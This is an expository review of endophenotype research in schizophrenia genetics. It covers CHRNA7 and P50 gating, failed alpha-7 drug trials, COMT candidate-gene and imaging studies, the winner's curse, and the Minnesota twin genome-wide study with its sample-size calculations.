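In 1997 Freedman and colleagues reported a genome-wide linkage study of nine families, each with several cases of schizophrenia, in which they had tested gating in 96 family members. At the marker D15S1360, within about 120,000 DNA letters of the coding part of CHRNA7, the P50 deficit gave a lod score of 5.30, or odds of about 200,000 to 1 in favour of linkage. No other region scored nearly as high. Schizophrenia itself gave a score of 1.33 at the same marker, or odds of about 21 to 1.

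Leonard, Gault and colleagues (1998), in *Further Investigation of a Chromosome 15 Locus in Schizophrenia*, attribute the gap mainly to how much each trait revealed about who carried the gene. In the nine families, 57 people had the gating deficit and only 36 had schizophrenia. Healthy relatives might or might not be carriers, so the schizophrenia analysis had to treat them all as unknown. The gating analysis could count relatives with poor gating as probable carriers and those with good gating as probable non-carriers.

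This result closely matched the earlier use of the ECG in long QT syndrome, and it looked like proof of the concept. A laboratory trait had produced strong linkage in a handful of families where the diagnosis had produced almost none, and the linkage was beside a gene that physiologists had identified by a different method. Arolt's chromosome 6 result for eye tracking, published a year earlier, had shown the same advantage over the diagnosis, but no one had a candidate gene to go with it.

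However, the score depended on a model of inheritance in which the deficit comes from a single dominant gene, and one copy of the risk version is enough to cause it. The model gave that version a frequency of 5 per cent, so about 10 per cent of the public would carry at least one copy (1 − 0.95² = 0.0975). It also assumed that nearly every carrier has poor gating, and it required the analysts to turn a continuous ratio into a yes-or-no trait. The Denver families seemed to fit the model, since about half of the relatives had the deficit, the proportion expected among a carrier's children.

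Freedman's group also ran a test that does not assume any mode of inheritance. On average, siblings share half of the marker versions they inherit from their parents. Pairs of siblings who both had poor gating shared 70 per cent at D15S1360, with a p-value of 0.0005. This is much weaker evidence than odds of 200,000 to 1, partly because the test uses only pairs of siblings and partly because it assumes no model of inheritance. A scan with markers every 10 centimorgans, as in this study, needs roughly 350 markers, so a p-value of 0.0005 would turn up somewhere by chance in about one scan in six. The earlier evidence on the receptor made chance a less likely explanation at this location.

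The evidence linking the region to schizophrenia, rather than to gating, was weak from the start, with odds far below the usual threshold for linkage.

### Attempts at replication

No other centre had recorded the P50 in families suitable for linkage analysis, so the replication studies tested for linkage to the diagnosis of schizophrenia instead. In 20 new families, Leonard and colleagues found a lod score of 1.46 at the marker D15S1360, although the markers on either side gave negative scores. Siblings with schizophrenia shared 58 per cent of their alleles at D15S1360, and the p-value of 0.0024 met a suggested standard for supporting an earlier finding.

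In *Characterization of allelic variants at chromosome 15q14 in schizophrenia*, Freedman, Leonard and colleagues (2006) counted nine studies with some evidence of linkage, in populations that included Azoreans, Germans, Han Chinese and Bantu-speaking Africans. The p-values in these studies ranged from 0.00005 to a barely significant 0.047. Two other groups had found no linkage, one of them in only five Canadian families. This record is better than that of the chromosome 6 finding, but it concerns whether the region affects schizophrenia and does not confirm that one gene there has a large effect on gating.

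In *Linkage Disequilibrium for Schizophrenia at the Chromosome 15q13-14 Locus* (2001), Freedman, Leonard and colleagues set a fair test for the endophenotype approach. The approach should produce replicable linkage and, eventually, the "discovery of pathogenic molecular changes".

### The search for the variant

Researchers first looked for such a change in the part of CHRNA7 that encodes the protein. Sequencing all ten coding segments revealed no change generally associated with schizophrenia. Researchers then turned to the promoter, the stretch of DNA in front of a gene that controls how much of its product a cell makes. Lee and Hung report that six of eight promoter variants lowered the gene's activity in cultured cells, which makes a biological effect plausible. The evidence linking promoter variants to the illness was much weaker. One common variant was associated with schizophrenia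 at a p-value of 0.041, and others were rare but appeared only in patients. Freedman and colleagues acknowledged that these variants did not explain the inheritance of risk in most families.

A second gene, CHRFAM7A, made the search harder. It formed during human evolution, when a block of DNA containing the last six of CHRNA7's ten coding segments was copied and joined to segments from elsewhere. It lies about a million DNA letters from CHRNA7. Its copied segments are more than 99 per cent identical to the originals, so it can be difficult to tell which of the two genes a variant belongs to.

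CHRFAM7A may also affect the receptor directly, because its protein lacks the part that binds acetylcholine. In cell experiments that Lee and Hung describe, one copy of this shortened subunit can join four normal ones, which leaves the receptor with three binding sites instead of five. Cells that make both proteins produce a weaker current in response to acetylcholine. Many people, including both patients and healthy people, carry a version of CHRFAM7A with two DNA letters missing.

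The two-base-pair deletion in CHRFAM7A is the only variant consistently associated with P50 gating. Rovný and colleagues searched for every association study of P50 gating up to October 2019 and found 109 tested variants. Of these, 37 had been significant at least once, but 81 per cent of the 37 had been studied only once. The reviewers called an association consistent if at least two independent samples showed it and positive results outnumbered negative ones. The deletion met both criteria, but it had no support from meta-analyses or GWAS as a risk factor for schizophrenia.

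The candidate-gene studies in this review, which also covered startle, averaged 153 participants. Even at the lenient threshold of p < 0.05, a study of that size has about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a variant that explains 5 per cent of the variance, and about a 14 per cent chance of detecting one that explains 0.5 per cent. These studies would therefore miss most small effects, and many of their positive results would be false.

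GWAS of schizophrenia have the large samples that these studies lacked. The 2022 analysis by Trubetskoy and colleagues compared 76,755 patients with 243,649 controls and identified 342 common risk variants, according to *Nicotinic Acetylcholine Receptor Dysfunction in Addiction*. Yet Wang and colleagues wrote that same year that genome-wide methods had still to replicate the association between gating and CHRNA7. Standard GWAS techniques may cover this duplicated region poorly, so they could have missed a small effect. They would be much less likely to miss a version of the gene that 10 per cent of the public carried and that had a large effect on schizophrenia, especially if it came with a distinctive pattern in the surrounding DNA, as the 1997 model requires.

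The linkage could still have been real in the original nine families. They might have carried rare mutations that matter little elsewhere, or the responsible gene might be near CHRNA7, just as the long QT gene was near HRAS.

### The 15q13.3 deletion

Losing a segment of one copy of chromosome 15, at 15q13.3, does raise the risk of schizophrenia. The segment contains CHRNA7 and several other genes, so people with the deletion have only one copy of each. OMIM's *SCHIZOPHRENIA 13; SCZD13* cites a 2009 analysis that combined a study of 2,500 people with published data from nine genome-wide studies of schizophrenia, autism and intellectual disability. The analysis found an association between the deletion and schizophrenia (p = 1.08 × 10⁻⁵).

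The deletion is far too rare to be the variant in the 1997 model. It also does not specifically implicate CHRNA7, because any of the missing genes, or several together, could be responsible. *The Human-Restricted Isoform of the α7 nAChR, CHRFAM7A* links deletions and duplications in the wider region to epilepsy, intellectual disability and autism as well as schizophrenia, and calls the evidence for a direct role of CHRNA7 in these disorders controversial.

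### Drugs for the alpha-7 receptor

If too little alpha-7 activity impairs gating and attention, a drug that activates the receptor might help whatever the cause, so drug developers did not need to wait for geneticists to find the variant. An effective drug would have been valuable because existing antipsychotics do little for the memory and attention problems that keep many patients from working. Most trials added the new drug or a placebo to the patients' usual antipsychotic and measured cognition with a standard set of tests, often the MATRICS battery.

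The first of these drugs was DMXB-A, a relative of a toxin found in marine worms. Olincy, Freedman and others in Denver gave it to 12 patients in a one-day trial in 2006 and reported improvements in cognition and P50 gating. A four-week crossover trial in 31 non-smokers followed. Peyrovian, Palaniyappan and colleagues (2025), in *Pharmacological and Mechanistic Interventions for Cognitive Impairment Associated With Schizophrenia*, report that the total MATRICS score did not change in that trial, although attention scores rose by 6 to 8 points on a scale with a standard deviation of 10.

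TC-5619 also had promising early results. In a 12-week trial with about 185 patients, those on the drug did better on a maze task after four weeks, but the advantage was no longer significant at 12 weeks. The company Targacept then tested it for 24 weeks in 477 patients. *Phase 2 Trial of an Alpha-7 Nicotinic Receptor Agonist (TC-5619)* reports no benefit for negative symptoms or on any cognitive measure. Tobacco users had a few better results, but these showed no consistent pattern by dose, country or sex.

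ABT-126 showed promise in the opposite subgroup, non-smokers. In the first trial, of 207 patients, the drug missed its primary endpoint overall but improved MATRICS scores in non-smokers, with a p-value of 0.001 at the higher dose. This is biologically plausible, because nicotine may leave smokers' receptors unable to respond to another drug. AbbVie then tested higher doses in 432 non-smokers, but the improvement in MATRICS scores did not recur.

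AVL-3288 instead strengthens the receptor's response to the brain's own acetylcholine, which might avoid making receptors stop responding. Kantrowitz and colleagues found no benefit for gating or cognition in a small crossover trial published in 2020.

Encenicline got furthest. In its phase 2 trial, 317 patients took one of two doses or a placebo for three months. BioCentury's *Encenicline* (2015) gives p-values for the main cognitive score of 0.034 at the lower dose and 0.255 at the higher. Neither is below 0.025, the threshold under the simplest correction for testing two doses. Even the better cognitive result was a difference of only about a quarter of a standard deviation. Peyrovian and colleagues add that a rating of everyday functioning favoured the higher dose instead.

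FORUM Pharmaceuticals nonetheless ran two 26-week phase 3 trials with about 1,500 patients in total. Both missed their endpoints, the MATRICS score and an interview-based rating of cognition in daily life, according to FDAnews' *Forum Pharmaceuticals’ CIS Treatment Falls Short in Phase 3*. In a statement carried in American Pharmaceutical Review's *FORUM Pharmaceuticals Says Encenicline Phase 3 Clinical Trial for Schizophrenia Missed Primary*, the company mentioned an unexpectedly high placebo response and announced a major restructuring.

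Recio-Barbero, Segarra and colleagues (2021), in *Cognitive Enhancers in Schizophrenia*, pooled 13 trials of alpha-7 drugs, but did not include the two phase 3 trials of encenicline. They could combine four trials, with 414 patients, to assess cognition, and found no benefit in any area. In nine trials with 978 patients, negative symptoms improved slightly more on the drugs than on placebo, by 0.28 standard deviations. The confidence interval for this difference reached zero, and the reviewers had low confidence in the result. The cognitive result does not exclude a small benefit, because 414 patients split evenly would give only an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.28 standard deviations.

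### What the trials tested

High placebo response is a real difficulty in this field, but it only partly explains the negative phase 3 results for encenicline. Patients often score better the second time they take a cognitive test, and those in trials get extra attention from staff. If the placebo group improves a lot, a drug may have less room to add anything. However, the encenicline trials were large. If each phase 3 trial divided about 750 patients evenly between two doses and placebo, it had roughly an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.25 standard deviations, the size of the phase 2 effect. Two such trials would both miss a real effect of that size about one time in 25.

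The failed trials are therefore good evidence that these drugs, at these doses, do not improve cognition much in adults with established schizophrenia, but weaker evidence about gating. The original reasoning holds only if a drug keeps the receptor active for long enough, this improves gating, and better gating improves cognition. Most trials measured only cognition, so a negative result could come from a failure at any step.

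The few trials that recorded the P50 had mixed results. Gating improved in the one-day trial of DMXB-A, and a 10-day trial by Zhang and colleagues in 40 inpatients reported better gating with tropisetron, an anti-nausea drug that also activates alpha-7 receptors. AVL-3288 did not improve gating. All the trials were small, and none followed patients long enough to show whether a lasting improvement in gating would help them.

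The drugs may also have targeted the wrong receptor. *Comparative Analysis of Dopaminergic and Cholinergic Mechanisms of Sensory and Sensorimotor Gating* describes a study in which varenicline, a drug for quitting smoking, improved gating in patients. At low doses, varenicline mainly activates another nicotinic receptor, alpha-4-beta-2, which nicotine also activates. Nicotine's effect on gating in patients might therefore depend on alpha-4-beta-2, regardless of alpha-7's role in rats.

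Alternatively, gating may be a marker of risk without being a causal step towards the illness, in which case we would not expect improving it to help. The trials cannot settle this because they did not show that the drugs corrected gating. Interest in the receptor has since declined. Peyrovian and colleagues searched trial registries up to July 2025 and found only one new compound in phase 3 for cognition in schizophrenia, iclepertin, which acts on the glutamate system.

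## COMT Val158Met and the candidate-gene studies of memory and brain imaging

The alpha-7 research began with a laboratory trait and searched for the gene behind it, whereas research on the COMT gene began with a common variant whose effect on brain chemistry was already known. Researchers then tested whether people with different versions of the gene differed in memory, brain activity and risk of schizophrenia. The first results looked excellent, and dozens of other groups adopted the method.

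### How COMT affects dopamine

COMT (catechol-O-methyltransferase) is an enzyme that breaks down dopamine after neurons release it. In the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, transporter proteins clear much of the released dopamine. The prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, has few of these transporters and depends more on COMT. The enzyme accounts for over 60 per cent of dopamine breakdown in the frontal cortex, according to *A Functional Polymorphism in the COMT Gene and Performance on a Test*. Mice without the COMT gene have raised dopamine in the prefrontal cortex only, and they do better on a memory task.

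A change of one DNA letter in the human COMT gene replaces the amino acid valine (Val) with methionine (Met) at position 158 of the enzyme, or position 108 in its shorter form. The Met enzyme is unstable at body temperature and has about a quarter of the Val enzyme's activity. People with one copy of each version have intermediate activity. Both versions are very common, so researchers can easily find people with two Val copies, two Met copies or one of each.

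The prefrontal cortex helps people hold information in mind for a few seconds, an ability called working memory, and dopamine affects how well it does this. Amphetamine, which raises dopamine, makes the prefrontal cortex respond more efficiently to a memory task in healthy people, while in patients with Parkinson's disease who are short of dopamine it responds less efficiently. Many patients with schizophrenia do badly on prefrontal tasks, as do some of their healthy siblings. Researchers therefore hypothesized that Val carriers break down dopamine faster, which makes their prefrontal neurons work less well and raises their risk of schizophrenia.

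COMT also attracted interest because it lies in a region of chromosome 22 that is missing from one copy of the chromosome in about one newborn in 4,000. *Mapping the Schizophrenia Genes by Neuroimaging* puts the resulting increase in schizophrenia risk at about 25-fold. However, the deletion also removes many other genes, and people with only one copy of COMT should make less of the enzyme, whereas the hypothesis requires them to make more.

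### The 2001 study

Egan and colleagues (2001), in *Effect of COMT Val108/158 Met genotype on frontal lobe function*, tested the hypothesis in 175 patients with schizophrenia, 219 of their healthy siblings and 55 controls. The group also applied for a patent on using the genotype to detect impaired prefrontal function. Their application, *Effect of COMT genotype on frontal lobe function* (Weinberger, Egan and colleagues, 2006), gives the results in detail.

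The main measure was the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which a person sorts cards by colour, shape or number. The examiner doesn't reveal the rule, only whether each choice is right. After ten correct choices in a row, the rule changes without warning. People who keep using the old rule make "perseverative" errors. Scores were on a scale with a population average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, where lower scores mean more of these errors. The controls averaged 49.4, the siblings 45.2 and the patients 37.6, which is the order the liability model predicts for an endophenotype.

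Among the 230 patients and controls, the number of Met copies explained 4.1 per cent of the variance in perseverative errors (p = 0.001), and people with more copies made fewer errors. Adjusting for diagnosis, age, sex and education reduced the figure to 2.4 per cent. Genotype had no detectable relation to IQ or reading, which supported the idea of a specifically prefrontal effect.

The effect was not significant among the siblings, the largest group. A test of 219 people had about an 85 per cent chance of detecting the effect if the variant explained 4.1 per cent of the variance, and about a 63 per cent chance if it explained 2.4 per cent. Egan's group suggested that siblings with two Val copies who had stayed well might have other genes that protected them. This is possible, but nobody had predicted it. Chance is also a reasonable explanation, since the size of the effect did not differ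 significantly between the three groups.

Egan's group scanned far fewer people, using functional MRI, which tracks blood flow as an indirect measure of brain activity. During the scans, people did a task in which they had to remember what they had seen two items earlier. The group scanned 16 siblings (five with two Met copies, six with one of each and five with two Val copies), a second group of 11 siblings (three, five and three), and a group of patients. In the sibling groups, people with different genotypes did the task equally well, but those with more Val copies had more prefrontal activity.

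The researchers interpreted the extra activity as inefficiency, because the brain was working harder for the same result. Weinberger told Leff (2001), a reporter for BioWorld, that it was like getting "poorer gas mileage". The team had predicted the increase, since patients who do fairly well on such tasks also have too much prefrontal activity. But if Val carriers had shown less activity, the researchers could just as easily have described that as poor prefrontal function. In a group of 16, a correlation also has to account for about a quarter of the variance to be significant even at p < 0.05, so a study of that size can detect only large effects, or effects that look large by chance.

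To test for a link with schizophrenia itself, the group studied 104 trios of a patient and both parents. A parent with one Val and one Met copy is equally likely to pass on either, so if Val raises risk, patients should have received it from these parents more often than Met. They received Val 75 times and Met 51 times (p = 0.03). If two of the Val transmissions had been Met instead, the result would not have been significant (p = 0.07). Val made up 60 per cent of the patients' copies and 54 per cent of the controls', a difference that was not significant.

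Egan and colleagues concluded that the Val version slightly increases the risk of schizophrenia by impairing prefrontal function. They acknowledged that the genetic evidence for the increased risk was weak. Egan told Leff that the group would soon test COMT inhibitors, drugs already used for Parkinson's disease, in patients with schizophrenia. He expected patients with two Val copies to benefit most.

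### Replications in cognition

The first follow-up studies seemed to confirm the finding. Weinberger and colleagues describe one study of 73 healthy volunteers, in which people with two Met copies averaged 7.5 perseverative errors, compared with 13.0 for people with one copy of each and 12.2 for people with two Val copies (p = 0.02). They also found a difference between genotypes in 112 people with traumatic brain injuries (p = 0.04).

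But the volunteers did not show the same pattern as the original sample. People with one copy of each version have intermediate enzyme activity, so they should have intermediate scores. Instead they made slightly more errors than either other group, and the result depended on 13 people with two Met copies who did unusually well. In the 2001 study, people with two Val copies stood out by doing badly. Both results favour Met, so both counted as support, but they imply different relationships between the number of copies and performance.

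Results were also mixed for the P300, another candidate endophenotype for schizophrenia. The P300 is a brain wave that appears about 300 milliseconds after an unexpected sound. Two early studies linked it to COMT, but Bramon, Dempster and colleagues (2006), in *Is there an association between the COMT gene and P300 endophenotypes?*, found no significant effect of COMT on its size or timing in 189 people.

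By August 2006, enough groups had repeated the card-sorting test to allow a meta-analysis, *Effects of the catechol-O-methyltransferase Val158Met polymorphism on executive function* (2007). Its 12 studies had inconsistent results and were small, averaging about 160 people, with 1,910 in total.

In *Meta-Analysis of the Cognitive Effects of the Catechol-O-Methyltransferase Gene*, Barnett, Scoriels and Munafò (2008) pooled results for six measures, including card sorting, verbal recall and the same kind of memory task that Egan's group had used in the scanner. Most had no association with the variant. The exception was IQ, but the difference was only 0.06 standard deviations, or just under one IQ point, and Egan's group had found no association between IQ and the variant. On the memory task, the effect was in opposite directions in patients (0.40) and other people (−0.27).

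Barnett and colleagues also found signs of publication bias and smaller effects in later studies. They concluded that the variant has "little if any association with cognitive function".

### How small studies inflate an effect

Geneticists call this kind of decline the winner's curse. The first study to report an effect usually overestimates it by chance, because without the overestimate the result would not have reached significance.

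Suppose a variant explains 0.5 per cent of the variance in a memory score, and 100 laboratories each test 150 people. In a sample of that size, an association has to explain at least 2.6 per cent of the variance to be significant at p < 0.05, so every significant result will overestimate the true effect at least fivefold. About 14 laboratories will get a significant result, and their estimates will average about 4 per cent, eight times the true effect.

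If only those 14 laboratories publish, a reader will find 14 papers that agree on an effect of about 4 per cent. A meta-analysis of them will produce the same estimate with a narrow margin of error, because pooling reduces random error but can't restore the 86 missing results.

Replication doesn't immediately solve the problem either. A laboratory that believes the 4 per cent figure will calculate that it needs about 190 people for an 80 per cent chance of success. Its real chance with that many is about 16 per cent, and it would need about 1,600 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the true effect. Most such replications will fail, and each failure will seem to be due to different patients or a different version of the test. The few that succeed will also overestimate the effect.

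Flexible analysis makes false positives more likely. A researcher with COMT data can compare people who have two Val copies with everyone else, do the same for people with two Met copies, or use the number of Val copies each person has. The card-sorting test produces several scores, and the researcher can analyse patients and controls together or separately. If the variant had no effect and five of these analyses were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be 23 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for a single analysis. Analyses of the same data overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but the researcher may not notice having had more than one chance.

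The 2001 figure of 4.1 per cent is about what the example predicts for a lucky study of an effect one-eighth that size, and the decline that Barnett and colleagues found would be expected to follow. This evidence does not prove that the 2001 figure overestimated a small effect.

### Imaging and schizophrenia

The imaging results held up better, at least at first. Mier, Kirsch and Meyer-Lindenberg (2009), in *Neural substrates of pleiotropic action of genetic variation in COMT*, pooled the available imaging studies and found an effect of 0.73 standard deviations on prefrontal activation, with no evidence of publication bias. This is about 12 times the effect on IQ, which was 0.06. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.73, a study needs about 60 people, split evenly between two genotypes. For a difference of 0.06, it needs about 8,700.

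Supporters of imaging genetics argued that the disappointing cognitive results did not count against the approach as a whole. They reasoned that brain activity is closer to the gene than a test score is, and that people can compensate for an inefficient prefrontal cortex well enough that their scores don't reveal it. The argument is coherent, and it was the original reason for scanning people.

Finding no publication bias offers limited reassurance, because the usual tests check whether small studies report larger effects than big ones, and there is little to compare when nearly all the studies are small. Researchers also have many choices in how they measure the effect, since a scan yields thousands of measurements and they can look in any of several prefrontal areas.

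Support for the link to schizophrenia disappeared sooner. *The Genetics of Schizophrenia*, a 2005 review, described the Val/Met variant as "probably not associated with schizophrenia", though it left open a role for nearby markers. Egan's group had used prefrontal function to explain how the Val version raises the risk of schizophrenia. If it doesn't raise the risk, that explanation fails even if the imaging results were right.

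Some researchers replied that the main purpose of imaging genetics was always to show what a gene does in the brain, not to find disease genes. Scans can help with this once a variant has been firmly linked to an illness, but they can't establish the link, because a gene may affect prefrontal activity without affecting anything that matters for schizophrenia.

### Do endophenotypes have larger genetic effects?

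COMT was one case in a wider dispute about whether variants have larger effects on endophenotypes than on disorders. The argument that endophenotypes would make genes easier to find depended on this assumption, and by 2007 researchers had published enough association studies to test it. Flint and Munafò (2007) pooled those studies in a meta-analysis in *The endophenotype concept in psychiatric genetics*. They found that the effects on endophenotypes were no larger than those reported for other phenotypes.

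They also reviewed research on model organisms, laboratory species whose breeding and environment scientists can control. If genes have larger effects on traits close to the biology of a disease than on the disease itself, the difference should be easiest to see in these species. They found no support for this idea.

Flint and Munafò acknowledged that endophenotypes might be more reliable measures than diagnoses, but reliability helps only up to a point. If a variant explains 0.2 per cent of the variance in a trait, and measurement error makes up half the variance in test scores, the variant will explain 0.1 per cent of the variance in the scores. A test with no measurement error would double the apparent effect and halve the number of people needed. That is a worthwhile reduction, but the endophenotype strategy was supposed to allow studies a hundred times smaller.

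Goldman and Ducci (2007), in *Deconstruction of Vulnerability to Complex Diseases*, came to the opposite conclusion in the same year. The first genome-wide studies of complex disorders, including bipolar disorder, had just appeared. Goldman and Ducci compared the variants from these studies with variants that already had replicated links to intermediate phenotypes, and found that the second group had larger effects. They added that genome-wide studies had found few variants of large effect for complex diseases, while researchers had found several for intermediate phenotypes without genome-wide methods.

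This comparison is weak because the two sets of estimates came from very different studies. The disease effects came from very large samples and had passed a strict threshold, while much of the work on intermediate phenotypes used small samples and a threshold of p < 0.05. In the example above, a true effect of 0.5 per cent appears as 4 per cent in studies of 150 people, and it will sometimes replicate at that size. Goldman and Ducci would have found a large difference even if the true effects had been equal.

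Rose and Donohoe (2013), in *Brain vs behavior*, later made a similar comparison between brain imaging and cognitive tests. They collected studies from January 2005 to November 2011 on nine genes then considered well-supported risk genes for schizophrenia. These included DISC1, NRG1 and ZNF804A, but not COMT. Imaging studies mostly reported medium or large effects, while cognitive studies commonly reported small ones. A meta-analysis confirmed the difference, but effects tended to be smaller in larger samples.

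Rose and Donohoe calculated an effect size for each significant finding, and this choice could have produced the whole pattern. A difference between two groups of 15 must be at least 0.75 standard deviations to be significant, which by convention is nearly a large effect. With two groups of 150, a small difference of 0.23 is enough. Imaging studies tend to have fewer participants because scans are expensive, so counting only significant results will make imaging appear to have larger effects even when the variants do nothing. Rose and Donohoe themselves wrote that the role of sample size still needed to be worked out.

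### What larger samples showed

A fair comparison needed genome-wide results from large samples for both kinds of trait. Franke, Stein and colleagues, in *Genetic influences on schizophrenia and subcortical brain volumes* (2016), had data on 33,636 patients with schizophrenia and 43,008 controls, and on the volumes of several brain structures in 11,840 people. They calculated how much of the variance in each trait was explained by each of its strongest replicated variants, using variance in liability for schizophrenia so that the effects could be compared on the same scale. Individual variants had similarly small effects on schizophrenia and brain volumes, of about the same order as their effects on height in studies of that trait.

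This supports Flint and Munafò, though only for brain volumes. Franke and colleagues did not test brain activity, and noted that other imaging measures might be more informative about schizophrenia.

Goldman and Ducci were right about traits much closer to the gene. *The ENIGMA Consortium*, a review of an international project that pools brain scans and genetic data, reports that the strongest variants for gene expression, meaning how much of a gene's product a cell makes, each explain well over 10 per cent of the variance. The strongest variant for the volume of the hippocampus, a structure important for memory, explained 0.27 per cent, and the strongest for years of education, used as a rough stand-in for cognitive ability, explained 0.02 per cent.

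So effects do get smaller with distance from the gene, as the proximity argument predicts, but traits large enough to see on a scan have already lost nearly all of the advantage. At the genome-wide threshold, a study needs fewer than 400 people for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a variant that explains 10 per cent of the variance. It needs about 15,000 if the variant explains 0.27 per cent, and about 200,000 if it explains 0.02 per cent. On these figures, hippocampal volume is a better target than education, but 15,000 brain scans were still far more than any single laboratory could collect. Some of the difference between the two traits may also be another case of the winner's curse, because smaller studies can detect only larger effects.

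The early claims also look implausible when compared with results for polygenic scores. In the studies covered by *Linking Polygenic Risk of Schizophrenia to Variation in Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, polygenic scores for schizophrenia explained less than 2 per cent of the variance in every brain measure. The pooled COMT result of 0.73 standard deviations amounts to about 12 per cent of the variance in a comparison of two equal-sized groups. A single variant could in principle affect prefrontal activity this much without affecting schizophrenia, but that effect, though remarkable, would be of little use for explaining the illness.

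### The end of the candidate-gene era

Other candidate genes did no better than COMT. In 2015 Farrell and colleagues reviewed 25 historical candidate genes for schizophrenia, including COMT, in light of the largest genome-wide study then available. They concluded that studies of these genes had given no clear insight into the genetics of the disorder, probably because they had been too small.

Border and colleagues did a similar test for depression in 2019, looking for associations with the 18 most-studied candidate genes in samples of about 62,000 to 443,000 people. They found no clear evidence for any of the well-known variants, either alone or in combination with stressful experiences. As a group, the candidate genes were no more strongly associated with depression than other genes were. This is worse for the candidate-gene approach than finding small effects would have been, because it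 suggests that choosing genes by biological reasoning had been little better than picking them at random.

The COMT hypothesis was unusually well reasoned. The variant changes the enzyme, the enzyme breaks down dopamine in the prefrontal cortex, and dopamine affects working memory. But these facts don't establish how large any of the effects are. The brain has other ways to regulate dopamine, and thousands of other variants also influence cognition, so a variant with a well-understood mechanism can still make a difference of less than one IQ point.

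Brain-imaging studies outside genetics have since faced similar doubts about their sample sizes. In 2022, Nico Dosenbach, Damien Fair and colleagues analysed about 48,500 scans from three large datasets to find out how many participants a study needs to link differences in the brain to differences in behaviour. As samples grew, the effects shrank and the results became more reproducible. Alzforum's *Like GWAS, BWAS Need Thousands of Participants* compares the problem to the earlier genetic associations that failed to replicate.

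The typical imaging study at that time had about 25 participants. With that many, a correlation between a brain measure and a test score has to reach 0.40 to be significant at p < 0.05. If the true correlation is 0.1, a study needs about 780 people for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, and many more if it tests the whole brain and has to correct for the number of tests.

Researchers need a realistic estimate of an effect's size to choose a sensible sample size, and estimates from small published studies are usually too large. In an abstract for the Cognitive Neuroscience Society, Scheinost, Noble and colleagues describe an attempt to produce better estimates from 63 analyses of seven public datasets, the largest with about 40,000 people. A laboratory in 2001 could have used such estimates to judge whether scanning 16 people was enough.

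## Seventeen physiological measures in the Minnesota twin and family sample

The candidate-gene studies of gating and memory typically tested about 150 people, and each laboratory chose its own measures and analyses. In December 2014 William Iacono, Stephen Malone, Uma Vaidyanathan, Scott Vrieze and their colleagues published a much larger test of the endophenotype strategy in a single issue of the journal Psychophysiology. They used laboratory measurements and DNA from 4,905 people to search for genetic associations with 17 endophenotypes.

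### The measures and the plan

The participants were twins and their parents from the Minnesota Center for Twin and Family Research, which had spent 20 years collecting the data. Five laboratory procedures produced the 17 measures:

- Resting brain activity (seven measures): the strength of the brain's electrical rhythms in several frequency bands, recorded by electroencephalogram (EEG), and the speed of one of them, the alpha rhythm.
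- Skin conductance (four): how well the skin conducts electricity, which rises with sweating and so with arousal.
- Startle (three): how hard a person blinks at a sudden noise, and how much pleasant or unpleasant material changes the blink.
- P300 (two): the height of the brain wave that follows an unexpected stimulus, and an estimate of its genetic component.
- Antisaccade errors (one): how often a person glances at a sudden target when the task is to look away from it.

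The team chose its analyses in advance, applied the same ones to all 17 measures and published all the results together. Iacono explains that the team did this to avoid the usual causes of irreproducible findings. A fixed plan prevents researchers from adjusting the analysis to fit the data, and joint publication keeps failed searches from going unpublished. The team also didn't screen participants for illness, so the results didn't depend on a choice about whom to exclude.

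Few people in a general sample have schizophrenia, so the project could provide little evidence on whether the genes that influence a trait also raise the risk of illness. But it directly tested the assumption that the traits themselves have simple genetics.

### What the searches found

The main search tested 527,829 common variants one at a time. Other searches combined all the variants within a gene, checked candidate genes from earlier research, or looked at rare variants that alter proteins.

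In the main search, only antisaccade errors had a significant association with a single variant. The P300, which researchers have linked to more than half a dozen disorders, had none in 4,211 people, according to *Heritability and molecular-genetic basis of the P3 event-related brain potential* (2014). The earlier candidate genes did no better for any of the measures. The pseudonymous science blogger Neuroskeptic (2014) counted the results in *Psychiatry* and reported that over 89 per cent of the searches had found nothing. Eight of the 17 measures had no significant result by any method.

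The gene-level searches produced a few associations, such as one between the P300 and the gene MYEF2. Many of the genes have no known role in the brain, and all the findings needed replication.

The antisaccade result is also weaker than it looks. At the usual threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁸, a scan of 527,829 variants produces 0.026 false positives on average, so 17 scans produce about 0.45. The chance of at least one false positive would be about one in three if the tests were independent, but it is somewhat lower because many of the variants and measures are correlated. Lencer and colleagues later reported an antisaccade association in participants of African ancestry, but it was on chromosome 7, whereas this variant was on chromosome 2.

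The most thorough search used whole-genome sequencing, which reads nearly all of a person's DNA. Vrieze, Malone and colleagues (2014, *In search of rare variants*) sequenced 1,325 people and found 27 million variants, most of them too rare for the main search to have covered. They used these sequences to infer the variants in the other participants. With so many tests, a p-value had to be below about 2.3 × 10⁻⁹ to count as significant, so the antisaccade variant, at 3.8 × 10⁻⁸, was not significant.

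Two rare variants seemed at first to affect the speed of the alpha rhythm, but only about nine people appeared to carry each. When the team tested DNA samples directly, they found that software had inferred one of the variants wrongly. After they corrected the error, neither result was significant.

### Variants taken together

The measures were clearly heritable. In comparisons of relatives, genes accounted for up to 65 per cent of the variance in the P300 and about half of the variance in antisaccade errors.

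Genome-wide complex trait analysis (GCTA) can show whether common variants are responsible without identifying any of them. Some pairs of unrelated people happen to share slightly more variants than other pairs. If the pairs that share more also have slightly more similar P300s, common variants must influence the P300. GCTA uses this relationship to estimate how much of the variance in the P300 all the measured variants explain together.

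They explained 40 to 50 per cent of the heritable variance in the P300, or about 26 to 33 per cent of its total variance, and nearly all of the heritable variance in antisaccade errors. So the traits had a genetic basis, and the measurements were precise enough to reveal it. The searches likely failed because each variant had too small an effect to detect in about 4,000 people.

### How many people a genome-wide search needs

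Power is the chance that a study will detect a real effect. An association test produces a z value, the estimated effect divided by its standard error. If a variant explains a share R² of the variance in a trait and the study has N people, the z value will average about √(N × R²) and vary by chance around that average with a standard deviation of 1.

A p-value below 5 × 10⁻⁸ requires a z value above 5.45. For 80 per cent of studies to get past that point, the average z value has to be 0.84 higher, at 6.29. Squaring both sides gives the number of people:

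√(N × R²) = 6.29, so N ≈ 40 ÷ R²

If a researcher tests only one variant, chosen in advance, a z value of 1.96 is enough (p < 0.05). The same steps then give N ≈ 8 ÷ R².

| Share of variance explained | People needed, genome-wide search | People needed, one chosen variant |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4,000 | 800 |
| 0.2% | 20,000 | 4,000 |
| 0.01% | 400,000 | 80,000 |

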